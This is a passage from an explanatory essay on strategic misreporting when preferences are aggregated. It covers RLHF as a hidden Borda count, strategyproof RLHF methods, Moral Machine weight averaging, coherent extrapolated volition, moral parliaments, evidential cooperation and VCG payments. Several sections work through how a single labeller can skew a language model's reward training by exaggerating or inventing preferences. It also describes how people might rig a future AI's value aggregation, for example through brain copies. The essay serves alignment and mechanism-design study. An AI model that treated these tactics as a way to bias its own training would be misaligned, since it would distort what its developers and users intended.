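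A group is therefore more likely to contain a few skilled strategists among many honest members than to consist entirely of strategists. The mixed group can be worse for the honest members, as it was in the four-outcome example for the agent that stayed honest while its partner flattened its report.

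## What happens when AI systems are trained on many people's preferences?

Developers of chatbots combine many people's preferences when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show labellers pairs of responses to a prompt, and each labeller picks the better one. The developers then train a reward model, which gives every response a number, so that the numbers predict the labellers' choices as well as possible. Finally, they train the chatbot to write responses that get high rewards. The usual formula for the prediction is the Bradley–Terry model. If r is the reward, then

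chance that a labeller picks a over b = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Two responses with equal rewards each have an even chance of being chosen, and a gap of 1 gives the better one a 73 per cent chance. The reward model is trained on everyone's choices pooled together, without information about who made each one. RLHF turns many people's preferences into one set of numbers, so it is an aggregation rule even if nobody designed it as one. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, count it among several machine-learning systems that contain a hidden voting rule.

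### The hidden Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model trained on many people's preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often labellers prefer a response to the alternatives. This holds if there is plenty of data and every pair of responses is equally likely to come up for comparison.

When labellers always pick the response they prefer, RLHF ignores how much they prefer it. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose leaving it out gives 80 per cent of users 1 point of utility each and takes 20 points from each of the others. Users lose 3.2 points on average, but the response without the grant wins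 80 per cent of the comparisons, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

Labellers can also gain by lying. Here the labellers are the two agents from the earlier examples, with their favourites A and B, the compromise M and the dud D. For each response, the table shows how many of the other three each agent claims to rank below it.

| | A | M | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, honest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
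| Agent 2, honest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 1, claiming to like D second best | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total after the lie | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If both agents answer honestly, A, M and B get the same reward, even though both agents like M. If agent 1 claims to prefer the dud to M and B, A gets the highest reward, so agent 1, who favours A, has an incentive to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues derived this incentive from voting theory and did not look for labellers who act on it.

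### Averaging moral preferences

Researchers can estimate each person's preferences separately and then combine the estimates. The Moral Machine project asked millions of people whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues proposed describing each outcome by a list of features, estimating how much weight each participant gives to each feature, and averaging the weights across participants.

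*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies how this affects a minority. The model has two groups, and everyone within a group agrees. Each group reports its weights as an arrow of length 1, and the direction of the average arrow decides every case. The groups disagree on more cases when the angle between their arrows is wider. These are the results for a minority of 30 per cent when everyone reports honestly.

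| Angle between the groups | Share of cases in dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most.

If the groups are strategic, the minority may win nothing. Suppose the majority's true arrow points east and the minority's points north. If both report honestly, the average points 23 degrees north of east. But if the majority reports an arrow 25 degrees south of east, the average points due east, and the minority can't pull it any further north. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always respond this way, so it wins every disputed case in any equilibrium where nobody randomises.

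Such an equilibrium doesn't always exist. With a minority of 30 per cent, there is none if the angle between the groups is about 155 degrees or more. When the groups are almost directly opposed, the minority can gain by pulling the average to either side, and the majority can't counter both at once.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) fixes the problem for honest reports by using the angular mean, the arrow that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. In each row of the table, the minority would then win exactly 30 per cent of the disputed cases. But the majority would still have an incentive to lie. In the east–north example, it could make the result point due east by reporting an arrow 39 degrees south of east. On three real datasets, Baharav and colleagues found that people's weights were so similar that every method they tried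 treated everyone proportionately. The methods gave clearly different results only after the researchers selected participants who disagreed more.

Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives that remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Random dictatorship, which adopts the preferences of one person chosen at random, gives the 30 per cent minority a 30 per cent chance of getting its way, though the outcome depends heavily on luck. Taking the median of each weight separately also removes the incentive in their model, but a united majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

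### One labeller against nine

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what a single strategic labeller can do to a language model. In their model, k labellers each compare n pairs of responses. Each response has d measurable features, x₁ to x_d, and a labeller's reward for it is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where the w's are that labeller's weights. Labellers choose between responses with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model gives for their own rewards. A strategic labeller answers as somebody with different weights would. The developer wants a policy, meaning a way of choosing responses, that maximises welfare, the labellers' average reward.

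One method estimates each labeller's weights and then maximises a cautious estimate of welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one labeller can ruin the result by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. The example below uses their construction with ten labellers and made-up features.

| | Accuracy | Praise for a football team | Semicolons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
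| Response Q | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

Nine labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1. The tenth cares only about praise for the team, also with a weight of 1. If all ten answer honestly, response P has a total reward of about 9 and response Q has 0.01. But if the tenth labeller answers as if semicolons had a weight of 9 and the other features had none, Q's apparent total rises to 8.9996, just above P's 8.9991, and the developer trains the model to give Q. The tenth labeller gains 0.01, and the other nine lose almost all the reward they could have had.

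Labellers can exaggerate their weights without stating a number, by always choosing the response with more of a feature they favour. The method infers the size of a labeller's weights from how consistently they choose. If one response has a full point more of some feature, a labeller with a weight of 1 on that feature picks that response 73 per cent of the time, and one with a weight of 9 picks it 99.99 per cent of the time.

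This lie would fail if the developer rescaled everyone's weights to the same length, because Q would then get about 1 point against P's 9. Other lies would still work. Suppose two labellers have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two responses have features (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0). If both labellers are honest, the first response wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature by answering as if their weights were (1, −1), the second response wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and the liar's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With rescaling, the second response still wins, by 0.53 to 0.5. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

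### What a strategyproof method would lose

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove a limit on all strategyproof methods. With k labellers, such a method gets at most 1/k of the highest possible welfare in the worst case, so with ten labellers it gets at most 10 per cent. More data doesn't help, because the limit applies even if the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so labellers can rank the responses in any order. Each labeller values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost 0. If the training method doesn't use chance and labellers can't gain by misreporting their preferences, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only two possibilities. The first is that the method always picks one particular labeller's favourite.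 With ten labellers, that response could be worth almost nothing to the other nine, even if they all share a favourite that is this labeller's second choice. The average reward would then be about 0.1, when picking the shared favourite would give almost 1. The second possibility is that the method only ever chooses between two fixed responses, and nobody may want either.

The proof for methods that use chance has a gap, because it assumes that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and choices between two fixed responses. Gibbard's theorem on lotteries also allows rules that depend on one person's ranking without always picking that person's favourite. For example, a developer could pick a labeller at random and toss a coin to choose between their top two responses. Nobody can gain by lying about their top two, so this rule is strategyproof.

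The proof relies on a case where all ten labellers have different favourites but share a second choice. The coin-toss rule picks that second choice half the time, for an average reward of about 0.55, above the supposed limit of 0.1. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the same rule gets only 0.1 if everyone ranks the shared compromise third, behind two private favourites, and values all three at almost 1. The limit may well hold for lotteries too, but the proof establishes it only for methods that don't use chance. Random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best possible welfare if no reward is negative, so if the limit also covers lotteries, no strategyproof method has a better guarantee.

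### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the problem. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps.

1. For each labeller, find the weights that best explain their choices. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that are also plausible given the data. The more comparisons the labeller has made, the smaller this set is.
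3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each labeller and take the median weight on each feature. Do this for every possible combination of picks, which gives a collection of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the reward it would earn under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Lying about semicolons achieves nothing here. The ten reported weights on semicolons are nine 0s and a 9, so the median is 0. The median weight on accuracy is 1, and P wins.

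Taking the median of each weight isn't enough to make honesty the best strategy. Suppose three labellers have weights (1, 0.45), (0.2, 1) and (0.8, 0.2), and the developer must choose between responses with features (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0). The median weights are 0.8 and 0.45, so the first response wins by 0.625 to 0.6. The first labeller slightly prefers the second response. If they report a weight of 0 on the second feature, the median weight on that feature falls to 0.2, and the second response wins by 0.6 to 0.5.

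To rule this out, the algorithm's guarantees assume that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The achievable combinations then form a box with one dimension for each feature. The best policy turns a feature up as far as it will go if its median weight is positive, and down as far as it will go if it is negative. So each feature becomes a separate majority vote, and a labeller who wants more of it can do no better than vote for more. (With an even number of labellers, the rule must pick one of the two middle weights instead of averaging them. Otherwise, a labeller near the middle could gain by exaggerating.)

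If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the algorithm would be fully strategyproof. In practice the developer estimates them, and an estimate close to 0 may have the wrong sign. A labeller who answers more emphatically than it feels can guard against that. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most a labeller can gain by lying is

a constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here κ is smaller when the labeller's comparisons better cover the policies the developer might choose. It must account for all of these policies because a liar could push the result towards any of them. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the possible gain from lying.

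The second guarantee is that the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, provided the comparisons per labeller grow faster than the square of the number of labellers. The proof also treats the median weight as close to the average, which holds only if the two coincide in the population the labellers come from. If 60 per cent of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of −4, the median is 1 but the average is −1. The algorithm then turns the feature up when it should turn it down, however many labellers it has.

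The box is also a strong assumption, since a longer answer is usually more complete but less brief. Other researchers use different methods to keep labellers honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes using payments, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes giving truthful labellers more influence or pay over time.

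### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, let people vote on the model's decisions instead of on features. They keep the linear rewards but assume that the deployed model always chooses between two responses. They summarise everything it does in an impact vector:

impact = average over queries of (p − ½) × (x − x′),

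where x and x′ are the two responses' features and p is the model's chance of picking the first. Multiplying each entry by a person's weight on that feature and adding up the results tells us how much better off the person is than if the model tossed a coin. For instance, if the only query offers one response with 2 points more accuracy than the other, and the model picks it 90 per cent of the time, the impact is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Somebody with a weight of 1.5 on accuracy gains 1.2.

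Training a model then amounts to choosing one point from the set of achievable impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rule for choosing it is strategyproof exactly when each person gets their favourite from a menu that only other people's reports can change. They identify a large family of such rules, which they call voting by issues, but don't have a full list. For each query, a rule in this family depends only on which response each person prefers. It can count these votes in any way, as long as an extra vote never hurts a response and a unanimous choice wins. Nobody gains by lying, because an honest vote is best on every query and a person's welfare is a sum over queries.

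Random dictatorship belongs to this family because it picks each response with probability equal to its share of the vote. The developer doesn't need to store a separate model for each person. If 70 per cent of people want one answer and 30 per cent want the other, one model can give the two answers in those proportions. With many queries, a single model may not match every proportion, but it can give everyone the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, or come as close as the developer likes.

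These rules can't take account of how strongly people feel. If the two agents in the earlier three-issue example toss a coin on every issue, neither can gain by lying, and each gets 0.5. Adding up honest weights gave them 0.5 and 0.8.

Random dictatorship's welfare loss has no upper limit in the worst case. Suppose nine people prefer one answer by 1 point and a tenth prefers the other by 10. Random dictatorship gives the majority's answer 90 per cent of the time, which produces less total welfare than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. In each, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, because such lopsided disagreements didn't generally arise. But on the chatbot data it left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than a coin toss would have,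 as did ordinary RLHF and the policy that maximised total welfare.

The same paper shows that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof, which seems to contradict the Borda result. If the model gets the same mix of queries in use as in training, RLHF has the same effect on people's welfare as picking a labeller at random for each query and copying their choice. If labellers always choose the response they prefer, this is voting by issues, so each labeller does best by answering honestly.

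The two results differ because they make different assumptions about how the developer uses the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the developer trains the chatbot to find the single response with the highest reward. Agent 1 could then safely claim to prefer D to M, because D would not get the highest reward anyway. In the impact model, the same lie makes the model choose D over M more often, which leaves agent 1 worse off. If labellers are noisy, RLHF stops being strategyproof even in the impact model, because somebody who mildly prefers a response and would honestly pick it 60 per cent of the time can gain by always picking it.

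The classical impossibility theorems also do not apply to voting by issues, because they assume that people may rank the outcomes in any order. Here an outcome is a whole pattern of behaviour, and a person's preferences about it must be the sum of their preferences on each query. This rules out, for example, someone who wants two queries answered the same way but doesn't care which way. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume linear rewards, but in their worst case the developer must pick one response from many, so ten labellers can have ten different favourites. A chatbot choosing among countless possible replies is closer to that case than to a series of choices between two. The guarantees also hold only if the features capture what people care about.

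### When a model trains on its own output

A third positive result concerns models that learn from what earlier versions wrote. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) imagine two parties, a model's Owner and the Public. In each round, the Owner filters the model's outputs and trains the next version on the ones it keeps. The Public then decides which of the new version's outputs to share, and these join the data for the next round. If each party cares only about what the model writes in the long run, honesty is a weakly dominant strategy for both, so the process is strategyproof.

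Another theorem in the same paper explains why. In the long run, only the Owner's favourite outputs survive, and among those, only the ones the Public likes best. The Owner has no reason to lie because it already gets a favourite. Neither does the Public, since it can't add anything to the Owner's favourites and already gets its first choice among them.

In this process the Owner is a dictator and the Public only chooses among the Owner's favourites when there are several, which is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If agent 1 is the Owner and agent 2 is the Public, only A survives, so agent 2 gets 0.2 and the compromise that both value at 0.8 is eliminated. Falahati and colleagues also ran the process with the language model GPT-2, using an Owner that wanted replies of three or four words and a Public that wanted five or six. The average reply length settled at around four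 words. Both parties followed their true preferences throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether lying would have benefited either of them.

The theorem depends on the Owner's control over training. It assumes that preferences never change and that each new version exactly reproduces what the Owner selected. Suppose instead that the Public's filter shaped the next version as strongly as the Owner's. When the parties choose from large pools, each filter multiplies an output's frequency by a factor proportional to exp(reward), so two in a row multiply it by a factor proportional to exp(sum of the rewards). After many rounds, only the outputs with the highest sum remain. M would then survive, but either party could gain by exaggerating its preferences, as Ann did when she multiplied her restaurant scores by ten.

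## Which proposals for combining values are threatened?

How far strategic agents can distort a scheme for combining values depends on who supplies the utility functions, whether the suppliers know in advance how the scheme will combine those functions, and whether they can act on that knowledge. The table briefly describes how four proposals differ on these points.

| Proposal | Who supplies the utility functions? | Do they know the rule? | How could they exploit it? |
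|---|---|---|---|
| Preference utilitarianism: add up everybody's normalised preferences | Each person reports their own | Yes | By misreporting |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: do what people would want after ideal reflection | An AI works them out from people's minds | In outline | By changing their values or their numbers |
| Moral uncertainty: one person weighs several moral theories | That person | Yes | They would only fool themselves |
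| Evidential cooperation in large worlds: distant agents serve a shared compromise | Each agent estimates everybody else's | Each works it out alone | By favouring themselves in the estimates |

### When people report for themselves

Preference utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one that maximises the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences. Suppose a government applies this by asking citizens to score its policies, range-normalising the scores and adding them. Citizens know the rule and can write down any numbers, so they can use every distortion that a range-normalised sum allows. The people who compare chatbot responses for RLHF are in a similar position, although they can only choose between responses.

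The risk of manipulation comes from asking people to report their preferences, not from preference utilitarianism itself. Suppose a donor privately tries to follow preference utilitarianism when choosing between a charity in Argentina and one in Brazil. The donor guesses what the recipients want from what people generally want. The recipients don't know that anybody is adding up their preferences, so they can't influence the sum. The donor may guess badly, but not because anybody misled them.

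A government that distrusts comparisons between people might make only those changes that benefit somebody and harm nobody. This would give every citizen a veto. If 100 people want a bridge and one other person claims to hate it, the government can't build it, and the objector can demand payment to withdraw the claim. Under range normalisation, the bridge would win by 100 to 1.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

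*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a future superintelligent AI should aim to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's extrapolated wish is for box B. The AI would work from people's brain-states, so Fred would gain nothing by misstating what he wants.

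Under the rules Yudkowsky suggests for combining people's wishes, a person might gain by wanting something more strongly. Wishes count for more if people feel them strongly or have a settled philosophy behind them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Together, these rules would reward a group for becoming fiercely and consistently opposed to whatever it disliked. But later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decides that they may not belong in the AI's initial design, because rules that require compromise are hard to replace afterwards, so nobody knows how much the final rule would reward strong feelings.

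The reader who disagreed with Demski about altruists expected extrapolation to undo tactical changes of value, because your extrapolated volition should reflect your general strategy for changing yourself in different situations, not just who you are now. In the four-outcome example, agent 1 likes A best and values the compromise M at 0.8. If agent 1 changes itself to value only A, the AI can find the plan in the agent's history and keep counting M at 0.8, so the agent gains nothing from the change.

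Yudkowsky's proposal includes some of the mechanisms needed for this. Before counting a desire, the AI checks whether the person would want it included. It can also examine where the desire came from. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve is dangerous. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, and that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, so it leaves the desire out.

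But if agent 1's change is sincere, the altered agent has no such inner conflict. It values M at 0 and would want the AI to count its present desires, since counting the old ones might lead to M. Learning more won't change its mind, because it already knows that it altered itself and why. To count the old desires, the AI would have to override what the present agent wants in favor of what the earlier one wanted.

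Doing so as a general policy would also cancel changes most people would want to keep. Someone might set out to become kinder because kind people have more friends, and end up caring about others for their own sake. The motive was tactical, but it would be odd for the AI to treat that person as still selfish.

Changes to people's values are even harder to undo when they are made early. Suppose a sect learns decades in advance how the AI will work and raises its children to value only the sect's way of life. The children have no earlier values for the AI to restore, and they had no part in the plan. Extrapolation would remove whatever rests on factual mistakes, as it did with Fred's box, so devotion based on a false prophecy might disappear. A plain preference for one way of life might survive. A wish to become more devout could even grow stronger, because the AI considers what sort of people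 we want to be. The AI could also consider what the children would want after centuries of reflection, but Yudkowsky would give such distant wishes less power to make things happen.

So the reader's argument works best against changes that people would disown. For now, a better protection is that nobody could tell which change would serve their aims. To find out, the sect would have to predict how the AI would extrapolate the values of billions of people and what it would then do.

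A person could gain influence without changing any values by making copies of themselves. According to Arbital's reference article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an AI built on this proposal would consult the humans who currently exist. In Wei Dai's short story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Dr. Evil learns that such an AI will start in a week, so he scans his brain and stores a trillion copies. He gives each a slightly different experience so that the AI won't count them as one person. If there are eight billion other people, together they are left with 0.8 per cent of the weight.

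The AI could ignore copies that somebody made to gain influence, but copies made for other reasons could swamp everybody else just as thoroughly. One commenter imagined a scientist who happens to be using a trillion copies of himself to test a trillion hypotheses when the AI starts.

Another commenter considered counting only people who were alive at some earlier date, such as 2000. This would favour the groups that grew fastest between 1900 and 2000, and a cut-off of 1900 would favour those that grew fastest in the century before. A third suggested using the date when the idea of extrapolated volition first appeared, since nobody could have tried to manipulate the result before then. In the Dr. Evil scenario, set in 2045, a cut-off of 2004 would exclude nearly everybody under 41.

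Yudkowsky expects the AI to start by asking humanity for a better rule, which would let people correct the programmers' mistakes. But if Dr. Evil has already made his copies, most of those the AI asks will be copies of him.

### Moral uncertainty within one mind

Armstrong points out that extortion and negotiating tactics do not arise when a single agent is unsure which utility function is right, because it would be bargaining only with itself. If you are 60 per cent confident in moral theory X and 40 per cent in theory Y, you supply both utility functions and live with the result. Exaggerating what X recommends would only make you act against your own judgement.

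One of Armstrong's readers worried that people could still fool themselves by including impossible outcomes in the comparison. Suppose option 1 is worth 1 under X and 0 under Y, while option 2 is worth 0 under X and 1 under Y. If we include an impossible outcome worth 0.5 under X and 10 under Y, range normalisation shrinks the gap between the two real options to 0.1 under Y but leaves it at 1 under X. You would then have to be more than ten times as confident in Y as in X before choosing option 2. Someone who secretly hoped that X was right could easily think of such outcomes.

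Armstrong also assumes that the agent never learns anything that changes its confidence in the theories. Without this assumption, an agent may have a reason to avoid evidence for the more demanding theory if it will judge its success by whichever theory it ends up believing.

The parliamentary model, developed by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, deliberately brings negotiation back. You imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. Suppose theory X has 60 delegates, theory Y has 40, and they face two issues. Winning the first is worth 10 to X and 1 to Y, and winning the second is worth 1 to X and 10 to Y.

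| How the parliament decides | Value to X | Value to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each issue, no deals | 11 | 0 |
| Lottery on each issue, weighted by votes, no deals | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| X's delegates concede the second issue in return for the first | 10 | 10 |

Both sides gain from the deal under the lottery, but under majority rule X's delegates have no reason to make it, because they can win both issues without it. Bostrom therefore suggests imagining that the delegates believe the lottery will decide, while you actually take whichever option gets the most votes. The delegates then trade votes, and you don't have to choose at random. This works only because X's delegates don't know the real rule.

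Real negotiators might also make threats. Demski imagines two people splitting a dollar, one of whom can destroy $20 of the other's money at no cost to themselves. If the money will be destroyed unless they agree, the Nash solution gives the whole dollar to the person making the threat. In an imaginary parliament, you would have to carry out any threat yourself, so you can forbid threats. Bluffing fails too, because you already know what each theory values. A committee of real people, each speaking for one theory, would have neither protection.

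### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* begins with a game for 20 people who can't communicate. Each can either give everybody else $2 or take $5. Each person gets $38 if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone takes. Whatever the others do, a person gets $5 more by taking. But if you know that the others think exactly as you do, your decision to give is strong evidence that they will give too, and under some decision theories this is a reason to give.

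Oesterheld argues that a large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason as we do but want different things. They are too far away to communicate with us or repay us, but if we do some good by their values, that is evidence that they are doing some good by ours.

To get the most from cooperation, all the agents should maximise the same weighted sum of everybody's utilities. Suppose two agents each count their own utility double, and each can either keep 1 unit for itself or give the other 1.9. Both keep the unit, because they value it at 2, which is more than 1.9. Each ends up with 1 unit, but would have got 1.9 if both had given. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) proves that when agents can adjust their trade-offs smoothly, using different weights always wastes some possible gains.

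The harder problem is choosing the weights. Oesterheld rejects range normalisation because it gives all-or-nothing agents so much influence that an equally powerful agent who mostly wants one rare outcome might do better by not cooperating. Oesterheld would instead choose weights that give everyone the same expected gain, and considers variance normalisation a promising way to find them.

Treutlein replies that variance normalisation can also leave an agent worse off than if it had refused to cooperate. In Treutlein's example, agent 1 can help agent 2 by giving up a little of its own utility, while agent 2 can only take an action that hurts both.

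| What happens | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 helps | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 2 does harm | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Both act | −4 | 2 | −2 |

If the four outcomes are equally likely, both agents' utilities have the same variance, so the rule can add them directly. The rule requires agent 1 to help, and agent 1 gets nothing in return. The harmful action affects the result even though nobody would choose it, because without it the first two rows would tie after normalisation.

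Treutlein prefers a version of the Nash bargaining solution in which more common values have more influence. If xᵢ is what agents with values i get from the compromise, dᵢ is what they would get without it, and pᵢ is the prior probability that an agent has those values, the agents maximise the product of all the terms

(xᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ.

Under this rule, no group gains by being counted as two. If we split a group with a probability of 3/4 into two identical groups with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the exponents still add up to 3/4. In one of Treutlein's examples, three quarters of agents have one set of values and a quarter have another. Cooperation raises the first group's utility from 0.75 to about 0.92, and the second's from 0.25 to about 0.39.

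### Can an agent gain when others only estimate its values?

Distant agents can't see what anybody on Earth wants, so they have to estimate which values are common, perhaps by thinking about how evolution and culture shape minds. If one person here comes to value only A, those estimates don't change, and neither do the weights.

An agent's current values also give it no reason to switch to values that distant agents are more likely to know about. Better-known values get more from the compromise, and values that nobody else has thought of get nothing, but an agent that switched would be better off only by its new values. The gain from cooperating also depends on how many others agents think share their values. Treutlein considers a case with two equally common sets of values, in which each agent gets diminishing returns from serving either. Cooperation raises agents' expected utility by 41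 per cent if they think half of the others share their values, 5 per cent if they think three quarters do, and 0.6 per cent if they think nine tenths do.

However, agents who cooperate in this way treat their own choices as evidence about others. If I make my values all-or-nothing, similar agents elsewhere have probably done the same, and distant agents might correctly predict this and adjust the weights. But agents with other values would probably be making theirs all-or-nothing too. In the four-outcome example, two honest agents get 0.8 each, while two agents that value only their favourites get 0.6 each. An agent certain that its partner will do as it does is choosing between these two results, so it stays honest. Oesterheld concludes that there is no way to "game the system", because only sincere efforts to help others go together with sincere efforts by others to help us.

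This conclusion holds only if the two agents' choices are strongly correlated. If the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability q, honesty is worth 0.2 + 0.6q to the agent and flattening is worth 1 − 0.4q. Honesty is therefore better only if q is above 0.8.

Agents may also cheat without meaning to, because each one estimates the others' values and chooses the weights it acts on, and nobody checks. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), calls one such mistake "superrationalizing", which means believing that you follow an impartial rule when your rule favours your own values. For example, a group with popular priorities might decide that a rough guess about everybody's values is good enough, since a rough guess will favour popular projects, and expect everyone else to guess just as roughly. But agents with unusual priorities have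 no such reason to be careless, so the group won't get the help it was counting on. CLR argues that nobody can turn such differences to their advantage if they apply MSR properly, but concedes that this may be extremely hard.

Agents may also want to change the weights when they learn more. In an example from Oesterheld, two agents will share control of a distant cake machine. Each can send itself one cake or send the other agent 1.2 cakes. Agent 1 values a strawberry cake at 2 and a vanilla cake at 1, and agent 2 does the reverse. They don't yet know which flavour the machine makes, and we can suppose both are equally likely.

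| Policy | Value to an agent if the cakes are its favourite flavour | If they are the other flavour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own cake | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Choose the weights after learning the flavour, so that both gain | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Give both agents equal weight in advance | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Both agents do best on average if they fix the weights in advance. But if the machine turns out to make vanilla, agent 1 gets nothing and will be tempted to change the weights. CLR doubts that people can avoid this problem by committing early, because most already have a rough idea of whether their values would benefit. Someone who commits because they expect to gain can't take their own commitment as evidence that those who expect to lose out will also commit.

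### What the group loses

A rule that adds up people's reported utilities chooses the outcome with the highest total. If the reports are false, that outcome may not be the one its designers wanted, even if the rule is perfectly fair to honest people.

Suppose 100 people choose among A, M, B and D by adding their range-normalised utilities. Fifty have agent 1's utilities and fifty have agent 2's. If everyone reports honestly, M wins with a total of 80. If 26 people in the first group instead report 1 for A and 0 for everything else, A beats M 60 to 59.2. The 100 people then get an outcome with a true total of 60 instead of 80, but the reported totals don't show this loss.

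Everyone in the first camp gains 0.2, including the 24 who told the truth. Everyone in the second camp loses 0.6, though they were all honest. If 26 people in the second camp also flatten, A and B tie, and everyone's expected utility is 0.6 instead of 0.8. Honest people therefore lose most when the liars are all in the other camp, which is likely if only one camp knows how the rule works.

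## What can the designer of a scheme do?

A designer can make each agent pay for the harm its report does to the others. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, agents state how much money each outcome is worth to them, and the outcome with the highest total wins. Each agent then pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total for everyone else, which the lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* call its externality.

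Here are the usual two agents, with values in dollars.

| | A | M | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 160 | 120 | 0 |
| Total if agent 1 reports 100, 0, 0, 0 | 120 | 80 | 100 | 0 |

If both agents report honestly, M wins. Without agent 1, agent 2 would have had B, worth $100 to it, instead of M, worth $80. So agent 1 pays $20 and nets $60. If agent 1 flattens its report, A wins, which is worth only $20 to agent 2, so agent 1 pays $80 and nets $20.

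No other lie does better than honesty either. Whatever outcome wins, agent 1 is left with

its own value for the outcome + agent 2's reported value for it − 100.

Agent 1 can't affect the 100, so it wants the outcome with the highest sum of its own true value and agent 2's report. The rule picks that outcome if agent 1 reports its value honestly. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because they let agents hold any preferences over outcomes, whereas here an outcome includes a payment and everyone prefers to pay less.

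Agent 2 also pays $20. If the money leaves the group, each agent nets $60, which is what a coin toss between A and B would have given them without any payments. The group can't just hand the money back, because an agent's rebate must not depend on its own report. *VCG Mechanisms* (Levin, 2009) shows that rebates of this kind can't always return all the money. Suppose two people bid for one item, which the first values at 1 or 3 and the second at 2 or 4. The winner pays the loser's bid. Returning all the money requires rebates totalling 1 when the values are 1 and 2, and 3 when they are 3 and 4, for a sum of 4. It also requires rebates totalling 1 when the values are 1 and 4, and 2 when they are 3 and 2, for a sum of 3. Both sums add up the same four rebates, so the requirements can't all be met. Other kinds of payment would not help if agents may hold any money values. According to a theorem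 by Green and Laffont in the lecture slides *VCG*, only payments of the VCG form then make honesty always best while picking the highest total.

VCG also fails if agents can use false names. Suppose agent 1 enters twice and reports 100, 0, 0, 0 each time. Its favourite, A, wins with a total of 220. A would still win if either entry were removed, so agent 1 pays nothing for either.

### Finding a currency

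Under VCG, honesty is an agent's best strategy only if an extra dollar is worth the same to it no matter how much it has already paid or which outcome wins. For the total to measure welfare, a dollar must also be worth about the same to every agent. Suppose agent 2 is rich and cares a tenth as much about a dollar as agent 1 does. Its honest values are then $200, $800, $1,000 and $0, and B beats M by $1,020 to $880. Agent 2 pays $80, which hurts it no more than paying $8 would hurt agent 1.

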